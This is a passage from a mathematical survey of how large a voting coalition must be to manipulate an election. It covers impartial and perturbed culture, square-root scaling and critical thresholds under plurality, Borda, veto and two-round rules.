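These facts hold both for a particular coalition and for whether at least one capable coalition exists, and they hold for changing the winner as well as for electing any option. "Smoothly" means that the curve has no jumps or corners and its slope never exceeds some fixed number. There is therefore no critical value, say c = 2, such that in very large electorates a coalition of 1.9√n almost always fails and one of 2.1√n almost always succeeds. A coalition of 0.01√n has some chance of electing any option it likes, and one of 100√n has some chance of being unable to change anything. Mossel and colleagues take the lack of a jump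 as a sign that working out a manipulation is seldom computationally hard in practice.

Their proof represents an election as a point in space. With three options there are six possible rankings, and the point's six coordinates are the shares of voters who submit each ranking. Under a generalized scoring rule, a finite number of flat boundaries divide this space into regions, each with a single winner. Under plurality, for example, one boundary is the set of points where the library and the park have equal shares of first places.

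Under impartial culture, the average election lies at the point where all six shares are 1/6. An actual election lies at a distance of order 1/√n from this centre. To compare electorates of different sizes, Mossel and colleagues multiply distances from the centre by √n. The position of a random election then follows a multidimensional normal distribution that does not depend on n. Boundaries through the centre stay in place, while all others move infinitely far away as n grows.

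When one voter changes her ballot, one share falls by 1/n and another rises by 1/n, a total change of 2/n. If c√n voters do so, the total change is 2c/√n, or 2c after magnification by √n. Some coalition of this size can therefore change the winner if the election lies within 2c of a boundary. The probability that the election lies this close is the mass of the normal distribution within 2c of the boundaries.

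Each property of the limit follows from the shape of this band. When c is small, the band is thin and contains little of the distribution. However large c is, the band leaves out elections far from the centre and deep inside one option's region. The regions of all the options meet at the centre, so a coalition with any positive c can reach all of them from an election close enough to it. As c increases, the band widens steadily, so the probability cannot jump. A particular coalition can withdraw only its own members' ballots, so its reach is smaller, but the same reasoning applies.

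The constant in the second fact is more useful than the 386 in the first theorem. For plurality with three options under impartial culture, the proof shows that the chance that some group of ten voters among a million could change the winner is at most about 12 per cent. The normal approximation gives about 3 per cent.

### Willing coalitions under particular rules

Mossel and colleagues prove that a smooth curve exists for every generalized scoring rule, but they do not determine its height at a given c. Pritchard and Wilson had already determined that height in 2009 for scoring rules under impartial culture, in a study of how large the smallest willing coalition is.

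Finding this coalition means deciding how many voters with each ranking to recruit and which rankings they should submit. This is much simpler in a large electorate. Each ranking has about n/m! supporters and the coalition needs only a multiple of √n voters, so there are plenty of recruits of every kind. The runner-up is the easiest option to elect. The best recruits rank it directly above the winner, because their honest ballots help it least against the winner.

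Pritchard and Wilson prove that only two conditions then matter. The runner-up must catch up with the winner, and it must reach the average score of all the options. The second condition is necessary because the top score can never be below the average. More surprisingly, it is also enough to keep any third option from overtaking the runner-up.

Under plurality, each recruit switches from some other option to the runner-up, adding one vote, so the coalition must be about as large as the lead. Under Borda with m options, each recruit can narrow the gap by m − 2 points, or one point when there are three options. Under veto, recruits cannot raise the runner-up's score. If that score is below average, no willing coalition can succeed. Otherwise, the coalition must again be about as large as the lead.

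For three options and a million voters, their formulas give the following chances that a willing coalition of at most the stated size exists.

| Size of the coalition | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| 500 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 66% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 93% | 50% |

A coalition must be √3 (about 1.7) times as large under Borda as under plurality to have the same chance of success. Veto is almost as vulnerable as plurality to small coalitions but far more resistant to large ones. The safest rule therefore depends on the size of coalition that an election's organisers are worried about.

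The ranking of the rules also changes with the number of options. The next table gives the average size of the smallest willing coalition among a million voters, calculated from the same formulas. In the last column, each voter approves half of the options, rounded down, and each approved option gets one point.

| Number of options | Plurality | Borda | Approving half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 490 | 850 | 490 |
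| 4 | 370 | 470 | 420 |
| 5 | 300 | 350 | 370 |
| 6 | 260 | 290 | 340 |
| 10 | 170 | 200 | 280 |
| 20 | 100 | 150 | 240 |

As in Pritchard and Slinko's comparison, approving half of the options becomes safer than Borda once there are five or more. It is then safer against coalitions of every size. Plurality is never the best choice, since Borda and veto are both at least as safe against coalitions of any size. In theory, veto keeps its advantage against large coalitions, but Pritchard and Wilson found that this advantage is almost imperceptible with six options.

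The margin of victory is smaller than these sizes because it also counts changes that the voters would not want to make. Under plurality with three options, the margin is half the lead, because each supporter of the winner who switches to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes. It averages about 245 voters in an electorate of a million, compared with 490 for a willing coalition. Both measures grow with the square root of the number of voters. Xia reports that Pritchard and Slinko proved that the average margin of victory under impartial culture is of order √n for every scoring rule.

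Impartial culture makes manipulation look easier than it would usually be. Pritchard and Wilson chose the model because it produces narrow margins, and they note that it is least convincing with many options because it treats them as about equally popular. They also assume that voters outside the coalition don't respond to it. If the winner's supporters expected manipulation and voted strategically too, the same coalition might fail.

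### What each additional member contributes

A theorem about coalitions of c√n voters is of very little use for a coalition of one or ten. As the electorate grows, a coalition of fixed size becomes a smaller and smaller multiple of √n, so its limiting chance of success is zero. The normal approximation doesn't help either, because its error can be of order 1/√n, which is as large as a lone voter's chance of success.

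Xia proved that the chance of manipulation under impartial culture is of the order of B/√n or 1, whichever is smaller. This result covers such small groups because his proof bounds the probability of each individual combination of ballot counts. It applies to scoring rules with whole-number points, instant-runoff voting and four rules based on head-to-head comparisons. For instant-runoff voting and scoring rules other than plurality, the best previous lower bound on the chance of manipulation by a single voter was of order 1/n⁶⁷.

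The result does not specify the multiple of B/√n, but the table for three options gives examples. With 100 coalition members among a million voters, B/√n is 0.1. The chance of success is 14 per cent under plurality and 8 per cent under Borda, so the multiples are about 1.4 and 0.8. Each of the first 100 members therefore adds about 0.14 percentage points under plurality and 0.08 under Borda. Xia warns that the constants in his general method may be exponentially large in m, the number of options, so an organiser cannot calculate a coalition's chances from the formula alone.

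For a coalition whose members want the last-placed option to win, Xia's corresponding order is min(B/√n, 1)^(m − 1). The exponent arises because m − 1 independent differences between scores must all be small at once, and each contributes a factor of B/√n. (Under veto, such a coalition can never succeed.)

With m = 4 and B = 0.1√n, the chance of changing the winner is of order 0.1, while the chance of electing the last-placed option is of order 0.1³ = 0.001. For a coalition of 100 in a million-voter plurality election, the normal approximation gives roughly 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent. If the coalition doubles to 200, its chance of changing the winner slightly less than doubles, but its chance of electing the last-placed option increases about eightfold, to 0.8 per cent. A small group with an unpopular favourite therefore gains far more from recruiting than its initial chances suggest, although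 its chances remain poor until its size approaches √n.

### The best size for an individual member

The best bloc size of about 1.4√n, for members who settle the bloc's vote by an internal majority, also follows from the normal curve. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that in a large electorate a member's chance of deciding the election is approximately

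√(2/(πB)) × (2Φ(B/√n) − 1),

where Φ(x) is the share of the normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. The first factor, her chance of deciding the internal vote, falls as the bloc grows. The second, the bloc's chance of deciding the election, rises quickly at first and then levels off as it nears 1.

Because a bloc's power rises smoothly with its size, members lose little if their bloc is somewhat larger or smaller than the best size. In an electorate of a million, the best size is about 1,400, which gives each member a 1.8 per cent chance of deciding the result. In a bloc of 1,000 or 2,000, the chance is still about 1.7 per cent. A bloc member's influence also falls more slowly than a lone voter's as the electorate grows. If the number of voters increases from a million to a trillion, a lone voter's chance of deciding the result becomes 1,000 times smaller, but that of a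 member of the best-sized bloc becomes only about 32 times smaller.

Members of a bloc gain influence at other voters' expense. Gelman illustrates this with nine voters, each of whom has a 27 per cent chance of being decisive when they all vote separately. If three of them form a bloc, their chances rise to 39 per cent and the other six voters' chances fall to 16 per cent. If the other six then form two blocs of three, their chances improve, but everyone ends up with 25 per cent, less than at the start. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each group does better by acting in its own interest, but everyone loses if all groups do so. In large electorates divided into many large blocs, each voter's influence is about 20 per cent lower than it would be without blocs.

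The figure of 1.4√n depends on members being uncertain how the others will vote. Gelman notes that a coalition of like-minded people gains no voting power by his measure, because an individual member hardly ever swings the internal vote. If such people care only about getting the result they all want, they have no reason to stop recruiting at 1.4√n. Gelman also limits his model to legislatures and committees, because voters' preferences in large elections are too closely correlated to be modeled as coin tosses.

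## Proofs for electorates that lean or vote alike

The square root of n matters only because n independent voters, each equally likely to choose either side, usually produce a lead of about that size. Electorates that lean or vote alike produce larger leads, and a bloc then needs more members to overturn them.

### Four electorates of a million

The table compares the evenly divided coin-tossers with four other electorates of a million voters. The number after ± is the standard deviation of the lead.

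| Electorate | Lead among the other voters | Elections a bloc of 1,000 can decide | Bloc needed to decide 95% of elections | Needed bloc grows like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and evenly divided | 0 ± 1,000 | 68% | 2,000 | √n |
| Known lean of 51–49 | 20,000 ± 1,000 | practically none | 21,600 | n |
| Unknown lean between 45% and 55% | up to about 100,000 either way | 1% | 95,000 | n |
| Groups of 100 who vote alike | 0 ± 10,000 | 8% | 20,000 | √n |
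| Correlation of 0.01 between every pair | 0 ± 100,000 | 0.8% | 200,000 | n |

In an electorate of one million that leans 51–49, the expected lead is 20,000 votes. Chance typically moves it by about 1,000 in either direction, so the lead is nearly always between 17,000 and 23,000. A bloc of 15,000 is too small to change the result, but one of 23,000 almost always succeeds. With 100 million voters, the expected lead would be two million, so the bloc would still need about 2 per cent of the electorate.

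Now suppose nobody knows the lean in advance, and it is equally likely to be anything between 45 and 55 per cent. The expected lead is then equally likely to be anywhere from 100,000 votes for one option to 100,000 for the other. A bloc of 1,000 can decide the election only if the lead falls in the middle 2,000 votes of that 200,000-vote range, which happens in 1 per cent of elections. The coin-toss variation of 1,000 votes hardly affects this figure, because it moves about as many elections into the middle as out of it.

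In the third electorate, voters come in groups of 100, and everyone in a group copies the same person. The election amounts to 10,000 coin tosses worth 100 votes each. Heads minus tails has a standard deviation of 100, so the lead has a standard deviation of 100 × 100 = 10,000 votes. In general, groups of g voters multiply the typical lead by √g. Here a bloc needs ten times as many members as it would among independent voters, but that number still grows with the square root of n.

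The fourth electorate has the same slight correlation, ρ, between every pair of voters. With separate coin tosses, the squared lead averages n because the products of different votes average zero. Here each of the n(n − 1) products averages ρ instead, so the average squared lead is

n + n(n − 1)ρ.

Unless ρ is tiny, the second term is much larger than the first, so the standard deviation is about n√ρ. A correlation of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 100,000 votes. Even a correlation of one in a million, far too small for a survey to detect, raises the standard deviation from 1,000 to 1,414.

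An unknown lean has this effect because it pushes all voters the same way. A lean that could be anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent gives every pair of votes a correlation of about 0.003. In the last row of the table, the lean is assumed to follow a bell curve centred on 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of five percentage points.

Without such an assumption, the correlation between votes does not determine how often a bloc can decide an election. Suppose everybody copies a single voter in one election in 100, and everybody tosses a separate coin in the other 99. Every pair of votes again has a correlation of 0.01, and the lead again has a standard deviation of about 100,000. But a bloc of 1,000 can decide about 68 per cent of these elections, because voters toss separate coins in nearly all of them. The bloc's power depends on how often the other voters come close to a tie, and a few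 landslides can raise the standard deviation without making near-ties much rarer.

### A known favourite

In Procaccia and Rosenschein's case of a single favourite, the chance that a coalition much smaller than the electorate can change the result falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. If a million voters lean 51–49, a bloc of 3,000 has less than a 1 in 10⁶² chance of reversing the result, by the Chernoff bound.

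The square-root rule applies only when an electorate is very evenly divided. Among a million voters, a bloc of 3,000 can decide 99.7 per cent of elections if the split is exactly even, and 98 per cent if each voter has a 50.05 per cent chance of choosing the first option. If that chance is 50.2 per cent, the figure falls to 16 per cent, and at 50.5 per cent it is practically zero. The lean can be larger in a smaller electorate. With 10,000 voters, a bloc of 300 can still decide 98 per cent of elections when each voter's chance of choosing the first option is 50.5 per cent.

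A slight agreement among voters is just as decisive when there are more options. In Condorcet's model, voters tend to agree with a correct ranking, and a q of 0.51 is just above the value at which they choose at random. At that q, with three options, a million voters and the Borda rule, the best option leads the second-best by about 26,700 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. A coalition of 10,000, or ten times √n, can reduce that lead by at most 20,000 points, so it almost always fails. Perturbed culture, in which each voter adopts the same fixed ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks one at random, also produces a favourite of this kind.

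### An uncertain lean

If the electorate's lean is known, a small change in it can greatly change a single voter's chance of deciding the election. Among a million voters, that chance is about 1 in 1,250 if the electorate is evenly divided, but about 1 in 10⁹⁰ if it leans 51–49. I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981), in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*, treated the lean as random. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, endorse an argument they credit to Chamberlain and Rothschild, that a random lean is the more attractive assumption because it avoids this sudden change near an even split.

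For a known lean p, the chance that exactly half of n voters choose the first option is

C × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2),

where C is the number of ways to choose half of the voters. Plotted against p, this chance is a narrow spike around 50 per cent, and the area under the spike is exactly 1/(n + 1). With a million voters, the spike is only about a tenth of a percentage point wide. A curve that describes realistic uncertainty about the lean barely changes over so short a distance, so only its height at 50 per cent matters. If that height is f, the chance of a tie is approximately f/n, and a bloc that is small compared with n can decide the result with probability

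B × f/n.

If the lean is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, f is 10. A lone voter among a million then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result, and a bloc of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) applies the same principle to elections in general, estimating the chance of a tie from the height of the distribution of possible results at an even split.

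If an electorate's lean is only an estimate, a bloc may keep some of the power it would lose if the lean were known exactly. Suppose polls suggest a 51–49 split, but the true lean is uncertain and follows a bell curve centred on 51 per cent with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A bloc of 3,000 among a million voters has about a 5 per cent chance of being able to decide the result, compared with practically none if the lean were exactly 51 per cent.

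*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a lower limit on the chance that a single vote decides an election. Ord assumes only that the probability curve for the vote share has a single peak. Suppose the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning. The curve can only fall as it moves away from its peak, so on the side of 50 per cent without the peak, it is never higher than it is at 50 per cent. That side covers half of the scale and contains at least 10 per cent of the probability, so the height at 50 per cent must be at least 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Among a million voters, a single vote then has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being decisive. Ord argues that the chance cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion.

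Impartial anonymous culture extends this kind of uncertainty to any number of options. It is a model in which every possible set of totals for how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely. With two options, the first is as likely to receive 17 votes as 500,000, which is equivalent to drawing the lean uniformly between 0 and 100 per cent. Then f is 1, so a bloc of 1,000 among a million voters can decide only 0.1 per cent of elections. A bloc would need half a million members to decide half of them.

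In *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, Slinko (2006) proved that the same scale holds for every scoring rule and for rules that eliminate options in rounds by score. Under impartial anonymous culture, the probability that some coalition of B voters can change the winner is at most D × B/n, where D depends on the rule and the number of options but not on B or n. A coalition therefore needs at least a fixed share of the electorate to have a fixed chance of success. Slinko explains that voters in this model are more alike than under impartial culture, which makes close elections rarer.

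Slinko's proof counts near-ties. If first place is worth α₁ points, B voters can change the winner only if two options' totals are within 2α₁B points of each other. When all points are whole numbers, only 4α₁B + 1 differences are that small. Slinko shows that under impartial anonymous culture each has a probability of at most order 1/n. In *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* (2004), he had shown that under impartial culture the corresponding limit is of order 1/√n for scoring rules that give a different number of points for every rank. Multiplying by the number of differences shows that the probability that B voters can change the winner is at most of order B/n under impartial anonymous culture and B/√n under impartial culture.

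Exact results for three options differ widely between the models. Slinko reports that under impartial anonymous culture and the Borda rule, a lone voter can manipulate a large election with a probability of about 25/(12n), or about 2 in a million when there are a million voters. Under impartial culture, the corresponding probability is about 800 in a million.

### Voters who resemble their neighbours

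People also influence one another locally, within families and workplaces. Baharad and Neeman's 1/√n result for scoring rules allows for such influence if the voters stand in a line that meets three conditions:

- Every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking.
- The ballots along the line form an ergodic sequence. In particular, the pattern is statistically the same wherever it starts, and averages over a long line settle at the same values in every election.
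- For every pair of options, the sum Σ √Var(E[dᵢ | d₁]), taken over all voters i from the second onwards, is finite.

Here dᵢ is the number of places by which voter i ranks the first option of the pair above the second, and it is negative if she ranks the first option lower. E[dᵢ | d₁] is the best prediction of dᵢ from the first voter's ballot alone. If that ballot gives no information about voter i, the prediction is always zero and adds nothing to the sum. The third condition therefore limits how much information one ballot can give about all the others combined.

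With two options, the proof requires the correlations between one voter and all later voters, ignoring their signs, to have a finite sum. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.98, and each further step along the line multiplies the correlation by 0.98, the sum is 49. The lead among a million voters then has a standard deviation of about 10,000, roughly the same as when voters form groups of 100 that vote alike. Even imitation this strong multiplies the required coalition only by a constant.

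Correlation between voters changes the scale if it fades too slowly with distance. If two voters k places apart have a correlation of 1/(2√k), the correlations sum to infinity. The standard deviation then grows like n^(3/4) and is about 36,500 votes for a million voters. Gelman and colleagues also describe models in which the spread of the average vote shrinks as a power of n other than the square root.

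Baharad and Neeman wrongly suspected that impartial anonymous culture is ergodic too, though they could not verify it. One way to generate the model is to draw coloured balls from an urn, with one colour for each ranking, and return each ball with another of the same colour. Over many draws, the share of each colour settles at a value that varies from run to run, so the model is not ergodic. With two options, every pair of voters also has a correlation of 1/3, however far apart they are in the sequence, so the sum in the third condition is infinite.

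Le Breton and colleagues connect impartial culture with its anonymous version by dividing the electorate into groups. Members of a group share a lean, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and different groups have independent leans. The model is impartial culture when every group contains one person, and impartial anonymous culture when one group contains everybody. For an electorate made up of couples, they find that a single voter's chance of being decisive is about 0.69/√n, compared with 0.80/√n for independent voters. The chance remains of order 1/√n as long as the groups stay below some fixed size. If the number of groups is fixed, so that each group grows with the electorate, the chance falls to order 1/n.

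Lionel Penrose, who analysed resolute blocs in 1946, later suggested a way to estimate their size from election results. Le Breton and colleagues recount that he squared the lead, divided by the number of voters and averaged over many elections. Voters who chose independently and were equally likely to back either side would give an average of 1, while groups of 100 who vote alike would give 100. In US presidential elections he found an average far above 1, and concluded that the voters had acted in blocs. A steady lean towards one party, or a different shared lean each year, would also raise the average, so a high average does not prove that blocs exist.

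### The geometry of Xia's four cases

Xia allows independent voters to have different leans and asks how likely a coalition is to succeed in the worst case. A hypothetical adversary picks a probability distribution over rankings for each voter, making the coalition's success as likely as possible. The adversary must pick from an allowed set, in which every distribution gives each ranking at least some fixed positive probability. The voters then draw their ballots at random from the chosen distributions.

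As in Mossel and colleagues' proof, each election is a point, and flat boundaries separate the regions where different options win. Suppose the library wins the honest vote and a coalition wants the park. The result depends on two parts of the library's region. The tie boundary is where the library and the park share first place. The reachable zone contains every point from which a coalition of some size could make the park win. The average election is also a point, and the actual election usually lies within a few multiples of √n ballots of it.

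| Case | Position of the average election | Chance that a coalition of B can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Irrelevant: B voters cannot succeed in any election of n voters | 0 |
| Exponentially unlikely | Always outside the reachable zone | Falls exponentially with n, whatever B is |
| Change at order √n | Can lie on the tie boundary | Rises with B until B is of order √n |
| Change at order n | Can lie in the reachable zone but not on the tie boundary | Exponentially small until B is a certain share of n |

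With two options, the space reduces to a line from 0 to 100 per cent, and the tie boundary is the point at 50. Suppose the coalition consists of existing voters who may switch sides. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the leading option, the average election lies one percentage point from the boundary. In an electorate of a million, 10,000 voters must switch to close that gap, so the coalition needed is of order n. Xia's theorem does not cover coalitions very close to this critical share. In this example, the normal approximation implies that 9,000 switchers are enough in about 2 per cent of elections, 10,000 in half and 11,000 in 98 per cent.

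If the adversary may choose any leans between 45 and 55 per cent, it can set the average at exactly 50, and the coalition needed to change the result is then of order √n. When the lean was drawn at random from the same range, a bloc of 1,000 had only a 1 per cent chance of changing the result, because a random lean rarely falls so close to 50.

The square root can apply even when individual voters lean towards one option. If half of the voters in an electorate of one million each have a 60% chance of voting for A, and the other half each have a 40% chance, the expected result is a tie and the lead has a standard deviation of about 980 votes. Xia gives a similar example for the Borda rule with three options, using two distributions that each favour some rankings but average to impartial culture.

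Under the veto rule, a coalition can be exponentially unlikely to succeed. Suppose that, on average, 20 per cent of voters rank the library last, 35 per cent the park and 45 per cent the rink, so the library wins. Voters who prefer the park to the library never rank the park last, so they cannot reduce its 35 per cent. For the park to win, the library and the rink would each need at least 35 per cent too, but the three shares would then total at least 105 per cent. Voters who prefer the rink to the library likewise cannot reduce the rink's 45 per cent. A willing coalition of any size can therefore succeed only if the percentages in the actual election are far from these averages.

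When the average election lies on the tie boundary, the coalition's chance of success is of order B/√n raised to the number of equations that define the tie. Under the Borda rule with three options, a tie for first place between two options takes one equation, so the chance of changing the winner is of order B/√n. A tie among all three takes two equations, which is why the chance of electing the last-placed option is of order (B/√n)².

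### Ballots altered before the coalition acts

Xia then adds a second adversary, who sees the cast ballots and may alter a share ψ of them before the coalition acts. This changes the result for impartial culture, however small ψ is, as long as ψ stays fixed while the electorate grows. Under common voting rules, the probability that the adversary can produce an election in which a single voter can change the winner now stays above some positive constant.

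If a million voters choose between two options by tossing coins, an adversary who can alter 0.1 per cent of the ballots can switch 1,000 votes from the winner to the loser. That is enough to erase a lead of up to 2,000 votes, and about 95 per cent of such elections have a lead that small. With 100 million voters, the same share is 100,000 ballots, enough to erase a lead of 200,000. The standard deviation of the lead is only 10,000, so the adversary succeeds practically every time.

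A lean protects an election only if the adversary cannot undo it. When a million voters lean 51–49, altering 0.5 per cent of ballots removes 10,000 votes from an expected lead of 20,000 and almost never produces a tie, while altering 2 per cent can almost always produce one. Xia proves this more generally. If the adversary cannot move any allowed average election to the tie boundary, a coalition of order √n has only an exponentially small chance of changing the result.

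Even given these results, a few faulty ballots would make a lone voter powerful only if the faults favoured the loser and matched the lead almost exactly. The adversary also controls far more than √n ballots, so it could choose the winner itself. Xia acknowledges that the adversary can do the coalition's work, and describes the adversary as a way to represent the worst case.

He also presents the second adversary as a way to bring strong correlation into a model of independent voters. This kind of correlation narrows the lead, whereas a shared lean or imitation within groups widens it. In a simpler example, the electorate is made up of couples who always vote for opposite options, so the lead is always zero and one added vote decides every election. Which way dependence moves the threshold therefore depends on whether voters tend to follow each other or offset each other.

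### Is impartial culture too unrealistic?

Gelman and colleagues call the coin-tossing model a natural starting point but "obviously unrealistic". For a million voters, it predicts margins of around 0.1 percentage points, but they observe that large elections are typically decided by much wider margins. Xia quotes the political scientist Hannu Nurmi, who judged that both this model and impartial anonymous culture "are poor proxies of political electorates".

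The choice of model has affected practical advice. A voter decides a US presidential election only if her vote decides her state and her state decides the Electoral College. If votes are coin tosses, her chance of deciding her state falls only with the square root of its population, while its electoral votes grow roughly in proportion to its population. A voter in a state with four times as many people would therefore have about twice the influence. Scholars concluded that the Electoral College favours large states, and some recommended weighting representatives by the square root of population. Gelman and colleagues reject both. They simulated elections by randomly varying the actual results of the 2000 election and found that voters in large states did not have disproportionate power.

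One could defend impartial culture as a limiting case that shows how much power a small coalition could have in the most favourable circumstances. Le Breton and colleagues' model of grouped voters supports this view, since impartial culture is the version with no correlation, and larger groups widen the typical lead. Xia's upper limit of order B/√n also supports it, because the limit holds for independent voters whatever their leans, provided that each has some minimum chance of submitting every ranking.

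The defence works for the order of magnitude but not for the exact numbers. Suppose 450,000 people are certain to vote for each of two options and another 100,000 toss coins. The lead then has a standard deviation of 316, and a bloc of 1,000 can decide 99.8 per cent of elections, compared with 68 per cent under impartial culture, where everyone tosses a coin. Impartial culture is therefore not the most favourable case for a bloc, even among independent voters.

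When voters share a lean or imitate each other, only one half of the square-root result is well supported. A coalition much smaller than √n has little power when voters are independent and even less under these conditions, though offsetting votes or deliberate interference can create exceptions. The claim that a coalition much larger than √n almost always succeeds is far less secure. In a large electorate, it fails if there is a known lean of fixed size, if the lean could be anywhere in a fixed range, or if a few groups make up most of the voters.

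## Proofs for coalitions that every willing voter may join

Suppose a coalition can be any size, so that everyone who prefers some other option to the one that would win under honest voting can join. Whether it can change the result then depends only on whether there are enough of these voters. François Durand, a researcher at Nokia Bell Labs, calls an election manipulable if at least one willing coalition could succeed, whether it has one member or 400,000. With two options no election is manipulable, since everyone who prefers the loser has already voted for it.

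### Impartial culture with no limit on size

Under impartial culture, about half of the voters prefer any given rival to the winner. If a million people choose between a library, a park and a rink by plurality, each option gets about 333,000 votes. If the library wins narrowly, about 500,000 people still prefer the park, which would win easily if they all voted for it.

Kim and Roush (1996), in *Statistical Manipulability of Social Choice Functions*, proved that the probability of this approaches 1 as the electorate grows under every scoring rule except veto. Pritchard and Wilson later derived the same result again. Kim and Roush also proved it for maximin, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is best. The coalitions need not be large, since the smallest willing one under a scoring rule is usually of order √n.

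Kim and Roush also asked how safe a rule can be if it treats all voters alike and all options alike. With three options, the highest achievable probability that no coalition can gain is strictly between 0 and 1. A well-chosen rule of this kind can therefore protect a share of large elections that does not shrink to zero as the number of voters grows, but no such rule can protect nearly all of them.

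Instant-runoff voting resists manipulation better than most voting rules. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) credit Lepelley and Valognes with proving in 1999 that, with three options, the probability that it is manipulable approaches a limit below 1 as the number of voters grows. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau extend the result to four or more options for the two-round system, in which the two options with the most first places go to a runoff.

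Impartial culture is a poor way to compare rules because so many of them reach the same limit of 1. It also has no favourite candidate, and a favourite greatly changes how many people a coalition needs.

### A slight favourite under plurality

The economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced perturbed culture in 1967 to study how often majority preferences form a cycle. Each voter adopts the same fixed ranking with probability θ. When θ is 0, the model is impartial culture, and when θ is 1, everyone agrees.

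Suppose the fixed ranking is library, park, rink, with θ = 0.1 and a million voters. On average, 250,000 people hold that ranking and 150,000 hold each of the other five. The library therefore gets 40 per cent of first places on average, and the park and the rink get 30 per cent each.

A coalition for the park can recruit only people who prefer it to the library, who make up 45 per cent of voters. This includes the 30 per cent of voters who already vote for the park. The other 15 per cent rank the rink first, the park second and the library last. If just over 10 per cent of all voters switch from the rink to the park, the park overtakes the library. With a million voters, the coalition therefore needs more than 100,000 people, while the square root of the number of voters is 1,000. With 100 million voters, it needs more than ten million people, while the square root is 10,000.

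The library's expected lead is always θ times the number of voters. As θ rises, the lead grows and the supply of recruits shrinks.

| θ | Library's lead over the park | Voters who could switch to the park | Can the park win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 158,000 | yes |
| 0.10 | 100,000 | 150,000 | yes |
| 1/7 (about 0.143) | 143,000 | 143,000 | borderline |
| 0.20 | 200,000 | 133,000 | no |

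Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, proves the general result for any number of options m. The favourite's expected share of first places is θ + (1 − θ)/m. The share of voters who prefer a given rival to it is (1 − θ)/2, because only people who picked a ranking at random can do so. If all of them vote for the rival, it wins when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m,

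which simplifies to

θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

This is plurality's critical value. It is 1/7 with three options and approaches 1/3 as the number of options grows.

The calculation so far concerns an average election. By the law of large numbers, the shares of voters in an actual election approach their expected values as n grows. If one side of the inequality is larger on average, it will also be larger in nearly every large enough election. The probability that a plurality election is manipulable therefore approaches 1 when θ is below the critical value and 0 when θ is above it.

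It approaches these limits exponentially fast. For θ above plurality's critical value θc, Durand's argument shows that the probability of a manipulable election is at most

2m! × e^(−2ε²n), where ε = (3m − 2)(θ − θc)/(2m!).

With three options and θ = 0.2, this is about 0.02 per cent for 5,000 voters. For 1,000 voters, the formula gives a number above 1, which is uninformative, but the normal approximation gives a probability of about 2 per cent.

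The jump at the critical value is compatible with the smooth curve that Mossel and colleagues found for coalitions of c√n voters. Chance moves each option's share of the vote by only about 1/√n, so in a large electorate even a small change in θ outweighs it. With a million voters and three options, elections go from almost always manipulable to almost never manipulable between about θ = 0.141 and θ = 0.145. This change would look smooth if θ were magnified by √n. Durand conjectures that at exactly the critical value, the probability that an election is manipulable settles somewhere between 0 and 1 as the electorate grows.

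### The two-round system and its decoy

Under the two-round system, a coalition for the park has to keep the library out of the runoff. More than half of the voters prefer the library to the park and would not join the coalition, so the library would win a runoff between the two.

With three options and θ = 0.1, the coalition cannot keep the library out. The library's 40 per cent come from people who don't want the park, so the park and the rink would each need more than 40 per cent to push it into third place, and the shares would total more than 120 per cent. The same contradiction arises for any θ above zero, because the library always has more than a third of the first places.

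With a fourth option, manipulation becomes possible if the favourite is weak enough. If the fourth option is a pool, placed last in the fixed ranking, and θ is 0.05, the library has 287,500 first places among a million voters and each of the others has 237,500. The coalition can draw on the 475,000 people who prefer the park to the library. If all of them vote for the park, it leads the first round but loses the runoff to the library by 525,000 to 475,000.

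Some members must therefore vote for a decoy, such as the rink. If 300,000 vote for the park and 175,000 for the rink, the first round changes as follows.

| Option | Honest first round | First round with a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 287,500 | 287,500 |
| Park | 237,500 | 300,000 |
| Rink | 237,500 | 293,750 |
| Pool | 237,500 | 118,750 |

The park then beats the rink by about 508,000 to 492,000 in the runoff. For this to work, between about 168,800 and 183,300 members must vote for the rink. If fewer do, the library reaches the runoff, and if more do, the rink wins the runoff. These figures assume that each voter submits a single ranking for both rounds. If voters instead vote again in the runoff, members who voted for the rink can switch back to the park, so the upper limit is a little higher.

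In general, the coalition must lift both the park and the decoy past the library's share of θ + (1 − θ)/m. The decoy has a head start of (1 − θ)/(2m) from supporters who prefer the library to the park and vote for the decoy honestly. The coalition has enough members if

2 × [θ + (1 − θ)/m] − (1 − θ)/(2m) < (1 − θ)/2,

which gives a critical value of (m − 3)/(5m − 3). With four options this is 1/17, or about 0.06, compared with 0.2 for plurality.

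Dividing the coalition makes the proof harder, because a winning plan may require fractions of voters. Durand gives a small example with a scoring rule worth 7, 6 and 0 points. Three voters rank the options A, C, B and five rank them B, A, C. A wins with 51 points to B's 35. The five B supporters could elect B if they split their second places 2.3 to 2.7 between A and C, but no split in whole numbers keeps both below 35 points. In a large electorate, rounding to the nearest voter changes each share by at most 1/n. Durand shows that below the critical value the coalition can always choose a plan with a large enough margin to still work after rounding.

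### Why instant-runoff voting is safe

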